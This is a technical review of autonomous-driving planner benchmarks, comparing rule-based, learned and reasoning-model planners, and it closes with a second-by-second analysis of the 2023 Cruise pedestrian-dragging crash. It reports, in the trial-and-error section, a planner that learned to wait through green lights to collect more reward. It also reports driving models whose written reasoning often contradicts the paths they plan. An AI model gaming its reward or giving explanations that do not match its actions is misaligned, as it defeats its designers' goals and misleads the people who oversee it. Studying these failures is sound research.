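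Refinement adds 12.8 points to Diffusion Planner on the hard scenes with reactive traffic, but 2.9 with replayed traffic. Some of the larger gain may come from selecting paths by criteria close to nuPlan's scoring criteria, rather than from the safety that rules provide, and that advantage would disappear on a real road. Look's lattice uses its own cost function and still comes within two points of PDM-Closed on Val14 with reactive traffic, but it is only a partial check. Look tuned the cost weights on 84 training scenes to raise the official score, so the lattice has some of the same advantage.

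The other fifteen textbook planners scored between 60.7 and 76.8 on the hard scenes with reactive traffic, a wider spread than the gap between PDM-Closed and Diffusion Planner. One rule-based planner's score is therefore weak evidence of how rule-based planners perform in general.

Imitation learning has improved since these planners appeared. In October 2026 *GRID-Planner* (2026) reported 71.15 on the hard reactive scenes, and *ExecDiffuser* (2026) reported a gain of 5.39 points over Diffusion Planner, which puts it at about 74.6. That is still slightly below the score of PDM-Closed, a planner from 2023, even though other researchers chose these scenes because PDM-Closed did poorly on them.

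Planners trained by trial and error have done better on ordinary scenes. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained a planner on 500 million simulated samples. It earned reward for completing its route and lost some for lesser faults such as speeding, while a collision ended the run. This kind of training avoids the compounding errors of imitation. The planner scored 90.6 on Val14 with reactive traffic, and GIGAFLOW, another planner trained this way, scored 93.8, above PDM-Closed. The table has no Test14-hard score for CaRL, so the comparison does not cover difficult scenes.

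Learning by trial and error still depends on a reward function that a person wrote. Jaeger and colleagues describe an earlier one, used in a different simulator, that rewarded the car for being at the right speed at every moment. Because the right speed at a red light is zero, some versions of the planner learned to wait through the green and collect more reward at the next red.

The selection of hard scenes also distorts the comparison, because choosing scenes where one planner fails lowers its score relative to planners that fail elsewhere. Look's lattice is 1.7 points behind PDM-Closed on Val14 with reactive traffic but 4.1 points ahead on Test14-hard.

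In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) examined what this kind of selection finds, using the 51 Val14 scenes in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. In 20 of them the simulation itself had failed, for example by starting the car off the road or making an object appear just in front of it. In another eight, the simulated traffic did something dangerous, such as running a red light. Thirteen were basic failures like getting stuck at a stop line, and only ten involved collisions with pedestrians or during merges. Test14-hard is a different set, but if it has a similar mix, many of its scenes are not edge cases in any useful sense.

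Ghosh and colleagues point out that PDM-Closed chooses its centre line once, at the start of a scene, and never revises it. Their planner, RAD, searches for a path again at every step, considers neighbouring lanes, including oncoming ones, and relaxes some traffic rules when something blocks the way. With these changes it scored 80.5 on the hard reactive scenes, 5.3 points above PDM-Closed. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the hard set mostly tests abilities that PDM-Closed lacked, and the size of the gain supports this. RAD isn't purely hand-written, though, because its candidate paths include typical ones extracted from recorded human driving.

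### Blocked lanes: interPlan

Hallgarten and colleagues built interPlan to test rarer situations. They edited nuPlan scenes to add parked vehicles, construction cones, crashed cars or pedestrians who step out as the test car approaches, or to give the car a destination that requires a lane change. The benchmark has 80 scenes, ten of each of eight types. A car that stays stuck behind an obstacle scores 0, and driving in the oncoming lane is not penalized where the car needs that lane to pass a parked vehicle or a crash. None of the planners had trained on the edited scenes.

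| Planner | Type | Overall | Construction | Accident | Jaywalkers | Partly blocked lane | Overtaking | Lane changes (three types) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | rules | 42 | 18 | 0 | 48 | 74 | 9 | 62, 62, 62 |
| IDM | rules | 31 | 0 | 0 | 66 | 0 | 0 | 61, 61, 61 |
| DTPP | learned | 25 | 18 | 18 | 44 | 10 | 0 | 40, 36, 34 |
| PDM-Open | learned | 25 | 13 | 0 | 56 | 36 | 8 | 29, 29, 26 |

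PDM-Closed came first, but neither it nor IDM completed any lane changes. They still earned about 62 points per lane-change scene by driving smoothly and safely in the wrong lane. These scenes supplied more than half of PDM-Closed's total and nearly three quarters of IDM's. Without them, PDM-Closed would average 30 over the remaining types, PDM-Open 23, DTPP 18 and IDM 13, so IDM would drop from second place to last among these four. PDM-Closed would still lead, largely because of scenes with partly blocked lanes, where moving over by a metre is often enough to get past.

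At accident sites, PDM-Closed stopped behind the crashed cars and stayed there. DTPP, which uses a learned cost function to choose among sampled paths, changed lanes before reaching them in some scenes. This is one of the few situations that a learned planner handled and the lane-following planners did not.

A planner can also score well by accident. PDM-Open receives no information about other road users, yet it did better with jaywalkers than PDM-Closed. It passed a parked car only because it failed to follow a bend. With ten scenes per type, a few lucky outcomes can change a score considerably.

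The two kinds of planner failed in different ways. In the lane-change scenes, the rule-based PDM-Closed never left the road or hit anything. Of the learned planners, PDM-Open avoided collisions in only 43% of these scenes, and GameFormer stayed on the road in only 30%. A robotaxi that behaved like PDM-Closed would rarely crash but would often need rescuing. These benchmarks convert both outcomes into points, and a 15-second scene doesn't show how a stopped car affects the traffic behind it.

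Later rule-based planners did much better on interPlan. RAD scored 72 and a version that adds a language model scored 74, while Diffusion Planner scored about 25 and *ExecDiffuser* 38. This shows that engineers can write rules for blocked lanes once they know the test includes them. It is weaker evidence about situations nobody has listed, because RAD's designers could work from the failures Hallgarten had published. Scores from different papers may not be comparable. *G2DP* gives Diffusion Planner 52.9 on interPlan, probably because it used a larger version of the test, with 335 scenes, that *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) describes.

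Combining planners also helps. In *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026), PDM-Closed and FlowDrive*, a learned model with rule-based post-processing, each propose a path at every step. A check rejects any path that would cause a collision, and a scoring function picks from the rest. Without any retraining, the combination scored 54 on interPlan, against 44 for FlowDrive* and 41 for PDM-Closed. On nuPlan it had 16 at-fault collisions, while each planner alone had 25. Le Large and colleagues credit the drop in collisions to the shared check, which brakes about twice as hard as the planners' own emergency stops. The higher score is better evidence than the drop in collisions that the two planners fail in different scenes, so one can often provide a good path when the other doesn't.

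### More realistic traffic: nuPlan-R

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the IDM traffic with a model trained on recorded driving. The model controls the vehicles that interact most with the test car, and the others replay their recorded paths. The simulated drivers can now nudge sideways, yield and cut in. By several measures, such as the distribution of time to collision, they behave more like the recorded drivers than IDM vehicles do.

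The planners' scores changed as follows. "Random" scenes are a general sample, and the hard scenes come from Test14-hard.

| Planner | Random, IDM traffic | Random, learned traffic | Hard, IDM traffic | Hard, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 91.3 | 90.5 | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
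| Recorded human drive | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |

On the hard scenes, the rule-based PDM-Closed now trails Diffusion Planner by 8 points, after leading it by 6. On the random scenes it still leads, but by 2 points instead of 8. The recorded human drives now score highest on both sets, which is a good sign that the traffic is realistic.

Peng and colleagues conclude that rule-based and hybrid planners had benefited from simplified traffic. The evidence for rule-based planners is fairly strong, although it comes from only two, PDM-Closed and IDM. The evidence for hybrids is thin because they tested only PDM-Hybrid, whose learned part has almost no effect on the driving, so its score falls whenever PDM-Closed's does. The experiment doesn't show how the refined Diffusion Planner would perform. Not every learned planner improved, and one that takes images of the map as input lost 1 to 2 points.

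The new traffic may also favor the learned planners, because both imitate recorded drivers. IDM traffic favored PDM-Closed for much the same reason. The replayed vehicles in the background give a further advantage to planners that stay near the human driver's path.

### What perfect perception leaves out

The controller also affects the scores. Ghosh and colleagues replaced nuPlan's standard controller with a more accurate one, and their learned planner gained 4 points on Val14 without any change to its paths. PDM-Closed depends less on the controller's accuracy because it simulates the controller's errors before choosing a path.

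A larger gap is that nuPlan always gives its planners the true positions of objects. Karnchanachari and colleagues added noise to the positions and sizes of detected objects, in amounts typical of a car's live perception, and a learned planner's score fell only from 67 to 64. But the noise did not remove any objects, and they did not test a rule-based planner. Look's camera-based experiment is closer to real conditions because the textbook planners had to rely on UniAD's detections.

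A nuPlan planner receives each object's exact position as a box with a label such as vehicle, pedestrian, traffic cone or barrier, so it would get no information about the van's hazard lights either.

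## Rare scenes from camera images: simulated drives, recorded clips and models that reason in words

On a real road, a planner has to work with whatever the cameras and perception software pick up. HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator, can test this in closed loop. It uses 3D scenes rebuilt from real drives in four public datasets and renders what the cameras would see from wherever the test car goes. It can also add cars that were not in the original drive.

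The 436 public scenarios fall into four tiers, which *PlanWAM* (2026) describes. The 80 easy scenarios have no added car, and the 157 medium ones usually have one that holds a constant speed. The 96 hard scenarios have more obstructive cars, a few of which steer at the test car, and in the 103 extreme ones most of the added cars try to intercept it. A run ends when the car hits something, leaves or finishes its route, or has been going for about 100 seconds. The score, which papers usually multiply by 100, is

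score = share of route completed × average over the run of [no collision × on the road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 7]

A car that drives faultlessly for a third of its route and then waits behind a parked van until time runs out scores 33.

### Swapping only the planner

Look used HUGSIM to compare UniAD's learned planner with the sixteen textbook planners. It kept UniAD's perception network frozen and changed only the component that chose the path. Look tuned the textbook planners on other recordings and used the same settings in HUGSIM, so they could not be tuned to HUGSIM's scoring formula the way some nuPlan planners are tuned to nuPlan's.

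Nine of the sixteen scored higher than UniAD's planner and seven scored lower. The best one raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8. It uses hybrid A*, a search that builds a path from short arcs the car could drive and checks the car's full outline against stationary obstacles. An optimiser then adjusts steering and speed over the next three seconds. The optimiser starts from several initial guesses, including one that brakes, and keeps the collision-free result with the lowest objective value. The runner-up, at 41.0, used the same optimiser on a path from a different search.

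All sixteen planners collided less often per step than UniAD's planner, but only those two also got further along the route. The others drove more slowly and covered less ground. The four planners that fix the path and search only over speed averaged 29.4, because they barely accelerated after the start.

The gain from the best textbook planner depended on what the simulator had put in the road:

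| Added car | Gain (± standard error) | Best textbook planner | UniAD's learned planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | +18.8 ± 4.2 | 45.4 | 26.6 |
| Oncoming | +17.8 ± 4.1 | 30.3 | 12.5 |
| Crossing | +15.1 ± 8.0 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| Same direction | +10.8 ± 3.4 | 54.9 | 44.0 |
| Several types | +9.8 ± 5.4 | 30.9 | 21.1 |
| None | +8.1 ± 3.0 | 67.4 | 59.3 |
| Steers at the test car | −1.0 ± 2.8 | 12.9 | 13.9 |

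UniAD's planner hit the standing car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the textbook planner hit it in 13. With an oncoming car, the textbook planner compares its own position with the other car's forecast position at each moment, so it makes room or waits. This check doesn't help when the forecast is wrong. UniAD's forecasts do not anticipate that a car will turn towards the test car, so the textbook planner does no better than UniAD's in that case. The textbook planner also left the route more often in turns, because UniAD's map of the drivable road often missed the branch it needed.

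UniAD's learned planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them the best textbook planner completed the route, and Look attributes these crashes to the learned planner. In another 131 both planners hit a car, so either perception or planning could be at fault. In the remaining 20, the textbook planner presumably left the route or ran out of time. The 31 runs are good evidence that UniAD's perception was sufficient for a better planner, though the two planners did not get identical input, because the cameras record different images once the cars take different paths. Look did not repeat the test with the simulator's true object positions, which would have shown how many of the 131 crashes better perception could prevent.

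The textbook planner starts more slowly than UniAD's planner, reaching 2.2 metres per second after one second against 3.5, but this caution doesn't seem to explain its gain. The gain was 14.6 points in the 110 scenarios where the two speeds were nearly equal, and only 4.0 points in the 133 where the textbook planner was much slower.

HUGSIM may favour the textbook planner because it does not penalise driving in the oncoming lane, which is the easiest way round a standing car. On nuPlan, which does penalise it, the same planner trailed the rule-based PDM-Closed. *TerraTransfer* (2026) also criticises HUGSIM's score for judging the path the model plans at each step, which the model may never drive.

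### A braking rule on the same detections

Two years earlier, Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) tried a much simpler rule in *NeuroNCAP*. The car keeps its speed and brakes only if UniAD has detected something within 2 metres either side of its path and no farther ahead than the car will travel in two seconds. At 10 metres per second, that area is 4 metres wide and 20 metres long.

They edited 14 recorded scenes so that the car would crash after about four seconds if it did nothing, and ran each scenario 100 times with small random changes. They also added a corrective optimiser like UniAD's to VAD, a similar research model, and ran both models with and without the optimiser. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in a crash.

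| Planner | Standing car | Oncoming car | Crossing car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking rule on UniAD's detections | 9.6 | 100 | 100 |
| UniAD's learned planner alone | 87.8 | 98.4 | 79.6 |
| UniAD with the optimiser | 34.8 | 92.4 | 78.8 |
| Braking rule on VAD's detections | 6.0 | 100 | 100 |
| VAD's learned planner alone | 96.2 | 99.6 | 81.6 |
| VAD with the optimiser | 28.7 | 73.6 | 49.8 |

The braking rule nearly solved the case it was written for, a standing car, but failed in every run with an oncoming or crossing car. Braking cannot prevent a head-on crash, though it made the impact slower. A crossing car probably enters the box that the rule checks when it is too late to stop. The learned planners crashed into standing cars that their own networks had detected, and UniAD detected the standing car 97% of the time at 5 to 15 metres.

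VAD combined with the optimiser crashed least overall, though still in 50.7% of runs, against 68.7% for the rule on VAD's detections and 92.5% for VAD alone. This is some of the clearest evidence for hybrids in camera-based tests. The optimiser also caused failures, because it moves each point of the path separately. In some runs it pushed points to the far side of the obstacle, so the car steered into the obstacle and sped up.

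### Newer learned models

UniAD dates from 2023, and newer models drive better. *WA-JEPA* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for its own model and four others on the same 436 scenarios. The WA-JEPA model first learns to predict features of future video, then learns to predict the scene and the car's path together. It was not trained on HUGSIM's images or any of the four datasets behind them. The table compares some of these results with Look's. The first score column is the plain average of the four tiers.

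| Model | Average | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 44.9 | 79.8 | 55.6 | 30.6 | 13.6 |
| Best textbook planner, UniAD's perception | 41.8 | 71.0 | 48.3 | 34.8 | 13.0 |
| DrivoR | 35.3 | 78.0 | 29.1 | 20.0 | 14.1 |
| UniAD (Look's run) | 32.0 | 63.2 | 33.5 | 21.7 | 9.6 |
| LTF | 26.3 | 66.1 | 15.5 | 12.0 | 11.7 |
| VAD | 16.1 | 42.0 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 6.3 |

The fall in score from the easy to the hard tier gives a rough measure of brittleness. DrivoR loses 74% of its score, UniAD 66%, WA-JEPA 62% and the textbook planner 51%. WA-JEPA is the best driver overall, but the textbook planner beats it in the hard tier, despite using a perception network from 2023.

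The comparison does not show whether WA-JEPA's advantage comes from better planning or better perception of the scene. Nobody has repeated the swap on WA-JEPA, and doing so would be difficult because the model predicts abstract features instead of a list of objects that a textbook planner could use.

Other papers report higher scores, but they use different versions of the simulator or the scoring, and UniAD's score ranges from 25.7 to 34.5 across these versions. Look's comparison lists 54.7 for the model in *TerraTransfer++* (2026), which was trained on 300,000 frames rendered from HUGSIM's own scenes and given the end point of the recorded route as its goal. Extra simulated training data raised the score of the model in *DriveZero* (2026) from 42.6 to 48.7, by Look's averaging. Its hard-tier score rose from 16.0 to 24.7, still 10 points below the textbook planner. Its extreme-tier score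 fell from 28.7 to 27.6, but both are about twice the score of any model in the table. Newer models do not always score higher, and *Latent-WAM++* (November 2026) reports 30.1.

HUGSIM is also a narrow test of edge cases because it adds only cars and mostly tests ordinary objects in bad places. NeuroNCAP could not render pedestrians or rain convincingly.

### Recorded rare clips: WOD-E2E

Recorded clips contain stranger things, such as a flock of birds in the road or a falling scooter. Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset has 4,021 clips, each 20 seconds long, of long-tail scenes that Waymo researchers found in less than 0.03% of their driving. One of its eleven groups covers narrow single-lane roads where the car has to overtake or pass a vehicle with its door open, as in the earlier example of the parked van. To check rarity, Xu and colleagues had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro rate clips from several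 driving datasets, and WOD-E2E scored as rarer at every level. However, the search for clips relied partly on Waymo's automatic labels, so it may have missed scenes that Waymo's perception software misread.

A model receives images from eight cameras, the car's recent motion and a command to go left, right or straight. It returns a path for the next five seconds. The test is open loop, meaning no car drives that path.

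Human raters decide what counts as a good path. They first find the earliest frame in which the critical event is visible. A prediction model then proposes up to 64 paths, and software narrows them to a varied set, usually of fewer than twelve. The raters choose three, including at least one good path, and start each at 10 points. They deduct 2 points for a safety fault, a legal fault or a late reaction, and 1 point for needless braking or poor progress.

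The benchmark scores a model's path by comparing it with each rated path:

score = rating × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

Here d is the sideways or lengthwise distance between the two paths divided by the allowed distance, whichever ratio is larger. At 11 metres per second or more, the allowance is 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise after three seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. At low speeds it is half as large. Suppose a rated path has a score of 10, and the model's path is 1.2 metres to its side after three seconds and 1.8 metres after five. The model's path scores 10 × 0.1^0.2 = 6.3 at three seconds and 10 at five, an average of about 8.2. The model gets credit for the best match among the three rated paths, and no clip scores below 4.

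The floor makes the scale narrower than it looks. In one clip, a model turned right when all three rated paths turned left, and it still received 4. If every clip earned either 10 or 4, an average of 8.1 would mean the model was right in 68% of clips and badly wrong in the rest. Real results are more mixed, but a model that averages above 8 can still make quite a few serious mistakes.

### Why distance to the recorded path misleads

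An older and simpler measure is the average distance between the model's path and the recorded one. It treats the recorded driver's choice as the only good one. If that driver slowed behind a cyclist, a model that would have passed safely gets a large error, while a model that stays close to the recorded path but clips the cyclist gets a small one. In WOD-E2E, some of the recordings also come from Waymo's own software, so scoring by distance would partly reward copying that software.

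Four end-to-end models in the results that *DriveMA* (2026) collects show how far the two measures can diverge:

| Model | Average distance over 5 seconds (metres) | Rater score |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | 2.81 | 7.54 |
| DiffusionLTF | 2.89 | 7.72 |
| UniPlan | 2.99 | 7.78 |
| FROST-Drive | 3.57 | 7.86 |

The ranking reverses completely. The conflict looks stronger in this small group than it is overall, though. Xu and colleagues found a mild positive relation between the two measures across 19 submissions, and DriveMA itself did very well on both. But they also found that WayNet had one of the smallest distances and a rater score well below most others.

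Measures that compute collisions automatically need exact positions for every road user, and it is hard to draw a bounding box around something like a flock of birds. Many of these measures also penalise leaving the road, even though that may be the right response to an emergency.

### The best scores so far

Poutine, the best of the 2025 models that Xu and colleagues describe, scored 7.986. DriveMA reached 8.079 in May 2026. In October, *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) reported 8.135, the highest published score, using Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 with a small added controller. In November, *NativeDrive* (2026) reported 7.86, the best score in its comparison among models trained without reinforcement learning.

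Progress in a little over a year has therefore been about 0.15 points on a scale from 4 to 10. Models still score lower on the hardest clips, which Waymo picked by hand. One version of DriveMA scored 7.25 on those and 8.06 overall. The training reward also matters. Poutine used the rater score as its reward, while AutoVLA, which is built on a similar language model, used distance to the recorded path and scored 7.56. The two also differed in their training data, so the reward probably explains only part of the gap.

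Alpamayo 1.5 is the same model that often planned to drive into stationary obstacles in the tests by Cercola and colleagues. Seo and Joa's controller changes how the model uses its reasoning, so it might have altered that result. But a model can earn the best rater score on recorded rare scenes and still have a basic fault that doesn't show up in the recordings. WOD-E2E also cannot settle whether rules or learning work better, because all the leading entries are learned models and the clips lack the object positions that most rule-based planners need.

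### Models that write out their reasoning

Most of the best recent entries are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which build on large language models that accept images. They output both text and a driving path. According to *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), early models described the scene or answered questions about it, while newer ones write out a chain of reasoning before they plan. In Alpamayo, a language model reads the images and writes its reasoning, then a second network produces the path from both the images and that text.

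The hope is that a model that can describe an unusual scene in words will draw on knowledge from outside driving. The text could also help engineers and investigators understand a mistake, provided it is related to the path the model chose.

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, tested this on KITScenes LongTail, a set of 1,000 scenes they recorded over two years. It covers road closures, accidents, construction zones, night, bad weather and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. Each planned path gets 0 to 10 points according to which reference path it resembles. A path like the expert's scores 8 to 10, the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed 5 to 7, a reasonable path that ignores the instruction 2 to 4, and a crash 0.

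A small text classifier extracts the steering and speed changes described in the model's text, and a set of heuristics extracts those in its planned path. Wagner and colleagues call a scene fully coherent if all of them match. In one scene, a model's text said that its lane was partly closed and that it would slow down and steer left, but its planned path went straight on at the same speed.

They also had a simple motion model carry out the actions stated in the text, instead of using the driving model's own path. The last column of the table shows how often this scored higher in scenes where the text and the path disagreed, excluding ties.

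| Model | Score of its own path | Fully coherent scenes | Score of its stated actions | Stated actions better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 14% | 4.69 | 38% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 16% | 4.30 | 46% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 4.40 | 44% | 4.55 | 68% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.18 | 33% | 4.31 | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.05 | 39% | 4.10 | 61% |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 39% | 4.42 | 80% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 3.65 | 50% | 4.01 | 76% |
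| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.57 | 30% | 3.89 | 85% |
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 29% | 3.90 | 86% |
| Molmo2-ER | 2.15 | 3% | 3.49 | 80% |

Full coherence is a strict standard because all four actions in a scene must match. Alpamayo 1.5 matched 61% of individual actions. If the matches were independent, all four would match in about 14% of scenes, close to the 16% observed. Even so, a reader who relied on its text would be wrong on about two in five actions.

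For eight of the ten models, the stated actions were better than the planned path. Wagner and colleagues conclude that these models reason adequately but have trouble turning the reasoning into motion. The exceptions are the two Alpamayo models, which drove best in the test and whose planned paths were better than their stated actions. Using a motion model to convert stated actions into a path also lowers the score, because a few steering and speed commands leave out much of what makes a manoeuvre good. When Wagner and colleagues extracted the expert's actual actions and put them through the same motion model, the score was only 5.93.

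Wagner and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models generalise better to rare scenes than other end-to-end models. Three of the four driving models that reason did better than all three without reasoning, which scored 3.52, 3.29 (UniAD) and 2.74. The fourth, AutoVLA, scored 3.13. It is doubtful that the written reasoning explains the advantage. When the researchers removed it, the scores of four models changed by between −0.06 and +0.16. When they made the two Alpamayo models write nonsense, the paths remained mostly sensible. Other differences between the reasoning models and UniAD, such as size and training data, are a likelier explanation.

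### Evidence that the words matter

Other experiments found a closer link between a model's reasoning and its path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites work by Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who disturbed the sensor inputs of an earlier Alpamayo model. The model's path shifted 5.3 times as much when its reasoning changed as when its reasoning stayed the same. But a disturbance strong enough to change the text may also change the path directly, so this does not show that the text controls the path. Wagner and colleagues changed only the text, so their experiments are better evidence of whether it does.

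Seo and Joa varied how strongly Alpamayo 1.5's text affects its path. The model builds a path in small steps, and they computed each step with and without the text:

step used = step without text + w × (step with text − step without text)

With w = 0 the text has no effect, and with w = 1 the model works as designed. Several settings were tested in closed loop in Alpasim, a simulator built from real drives.

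| Setting | Scenes passed (of 300) | Collisions at fault |
|---|---|---|
| No text (w = 0) | 243 | 21 |
| Half strength (w = 0.5) | 254 | 10 |
| As designed (w = 1) | 252 | 13 |
| Controller chooses w at each step | 262 | 7 |

Removing the text increased collisions from 13 to 21, so the text appeared to help here. Wagner and colleagues saw no such loss, perhaps because they scored a single plan in each scene, which gave errors no chance to build up. The differences in scenes passed are small, given that each scene was run only once. In one example, the text called for a lane change that the scene did not allow, and the unmodified model followed it away from the recorded path. The controller reduced the text's influence in that scene.

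A model's text and path could agree and both be wrong, for example if it describes an obstacle that isn't there and swerves around it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) argues that agreement is necessary but not sufficient, and its method also checks whether the text matches the scene. Training that improves driving may not improve the text. *Drive the Thoughts* cites a human evaluation in which reinforcement learning often improved the paths of Alpamayo models while their reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

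DriveMA reduces the text to a short statement of the intended action, which software can check against the path, and rewards the model during training when the two match. *Commit2Drive* (2026) notes that such training encourages consistency but doesn't guarantee it, and that guarantees still come mainly from rule-based components outside the model.

### Reasoning as a training aid

Written reasoning can also be useful if the car doesn't produce it while driving. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects 20,000 clips of rare scenes, about 105 hours, from Motional's cars in Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, Los Angeles and Boston. It includes a clip only if the unusual element changed how the car drove. A burning car on the far side of a motorway would count only if the traffic around it made Motional's car slow down. Language models wrote most of the annotations, and human experts checked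 them. The annotations cover where things are, why the car acted as it did and what would have happened if it had acted otherwise.

The researchers trained several versions of their own model, nuVLA, on the same clips, changing only the kind of reasoning in the training data. The version trained on paths alone scored 64.98 out of 100, and the version trained with all three kinds of reasoning scored 73.09. The share of plans that stayed on the road rose from 92.1% to 96.3%. UniAD and AutoVLA, trained on the same data, scored 55.65 and 59.05. Alpamayo 1.5, which had no such training, scored 50.45, the lowest in this test of rare scenes, although it did well in the other two tests.

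These gains come from an open-loop test in which similarity to the recorded path has the largest weight. The language model that wrote the explanations also had access to the recorded path, so the explanations may have partly trained nuVLA to do what this score rewards. But the full version scored highest under all five sets of weights the researchers tried.

Writing out the reasoning while driving did not help. A version that did so scored 70.23 and took 1.7 seconds per plan on a workstation graphics card, while the comparable version that planned directly scored 70.91 and took 0.2 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 24 metres in 1.7 seconds and 3 metres in 0.2 seconds.

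### What carries over to commercial fleets

The scores themselves probably do not carry over to companies' models, because companies have far more data. At Waymo's rate of 0.03%, a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week would encounter about 600 miles of long-tail scenes. At 25 miles per hour, that is 24 hours a week, slightly more than all of WOD-E2E. Companies also train on their own cameras and in their own cities. A version of nuVLA trained on NAVSIM, which consists mostly of ordinary driving, scored 12 points lower on nuReasoning than one trained on nuReasoning, so tests of public models in unfamiliar settings understate what a fleet's model could do with its own cameras and in its own cities.

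More data may not remove the fault that the planner swap exposed, in which the network detects a standing car but the planner drives into it. Alpamayo 1.5, a much newer model, showed a similar fault in the obstacle test. Explicit collision checks helped in both cases, and Waymo describes a checking layer in its cars. Research models that drive without one are therefore a poor guide to how often a robotaxi would crash, though they help show which errors a checker has to catch. A checker that relies on forecasts can still fail when another driver does something the forecasts did not include.

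The largest reasoning models are also too slow for a car's computer. *AutoE2E* (2026) describes the usual solution, distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to copy the large one. It notes that Nvidia intends Alpamayo mainly as a teacher for smaller models. Results for the teacher may not hold for the smaller model in the car, especially in rare scenes with few examples in the distillation data.

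No company has published scores for its production software on these benchmarks. Waymo's baseline for WOD-E2E is a simplified model trained only on the public clips.

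## The Cruise pedestrian dragging of October 2023

Cruise gave a rare public account of how production software failed after one of its driverless cars ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, stopped, and then dragged her along the street. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Cruise (2024) released two reports it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the main report, which deals mostly with what the company told regulators. The engineering consultancy Exponent wrote an appendix on the technical causes, but Cruise blacked out large parts of it, including whole pages on the collision and on what the car did next. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines scattered through both reports into one.

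### The crash, second by second

The Cruise car, with nobody inside, was waiting at a red light in the right-hand lane. A Nissan with a human driver was waiting in the lane to its left. The light turned green about 10 seconds before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, and both cars set off across the junction.

The pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection 7.9 seconds before the collision, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The Cruise car had been tracking her for 30 seconds. It was travelling at 5.5 mph, and its software predicted that she would be out of its lane before it arrived, so it kept accelerating. She crossed the lane in 2.6 seconds, by which time the car had reached 13.5 mph.

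She then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The paths that Cruise's software predicted for her and the Nissan were now consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for that possibility when it planned the Cruise car's own path. The Cruise car moved slightly to the right within its lane and continued to speed up.

The Nissan hit the pedestrian at 21.7 mph without braking, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. She went onto its hood and then its roof, and came off about 1.7 seconds later. The Cruise car was in the next lane, a little behind, travelling at 17.6 mph. Its software stopped tracking her 2.0 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, and after that recognised her only intermittently.

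The pedestrian landed face down in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, when the car was 21.5 feet away and traveling at 18.4 mph. With 0.41 seconds left, the software's collision checker predicted a crash with "occupied space", meaning something solid that the software had not identified. The software issued the command to brake and steer right with 0.25 seconds left. The car had reached 19.1 mph by then, and it hit her at 18.6 mph.

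The Cruise car's left front wheel ran over the pedestrian, and the car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. It moved off again 0.05 seconds later to find a stopping place out of traffic, with her still underneath. It reached 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet. Her body held the car back, and a wheel began to slip. When the left rear wheel's rotation differed too much from that of the others, a fault monitor triggered a stop. The car came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact with a rear tyre on her legs. She survived with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

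### Could the car have stopped in time?

Exponent calculated that a brake command at 0.78 seconds, the moment she landed, would have avoided contact completely. The arithmetic supports this. At 18.4 mph a car covers 27 feet per second. Braking at 0.8 g, or about 26 feet per second squared, it stops in

27² / (2 × 26) = 14 feet

She was 21.5 feet away, which left the car about 7 feet, or a little over a quarter of a second, before it had to brake to avoid hitting her. Exponent's braking times imply slightly weaker braking, a little over 0.7 g, which would leave about 0.2 seconds.

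That margin is small, and the brakes need some of it to respond. Exponent's figure of 0.78 seconds already allows for this lag but leaves no time for the software to register the pedestrian and order a stop, so the car could have stopped in time only if its software had reacted instantly. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, accepts that a real system may need some delay.

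On the same assumptions, brakes that took hold 0.4 seconds after she landed would not have prevented the collision, but they would have cut the impact speed to about 9 mph. At 0.6 seconds, the impact speed would have been about 15 mph. Exponent agrees that earlier braking could have made the collision less severe, but it did not calculate by how much.

If the Cruise car had reacted when the Nissan hit the pedestrian, it would have had far more time. Exponent concludes that the car might still have hit her, which is hard to reconcile with its own calculation. The Nissan hit her more than two seconds before the last moment a brake command would have worked. When the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car was about 77 feet from where it later hit her, and it needed about 13 feet to stop from 17.6 mph.

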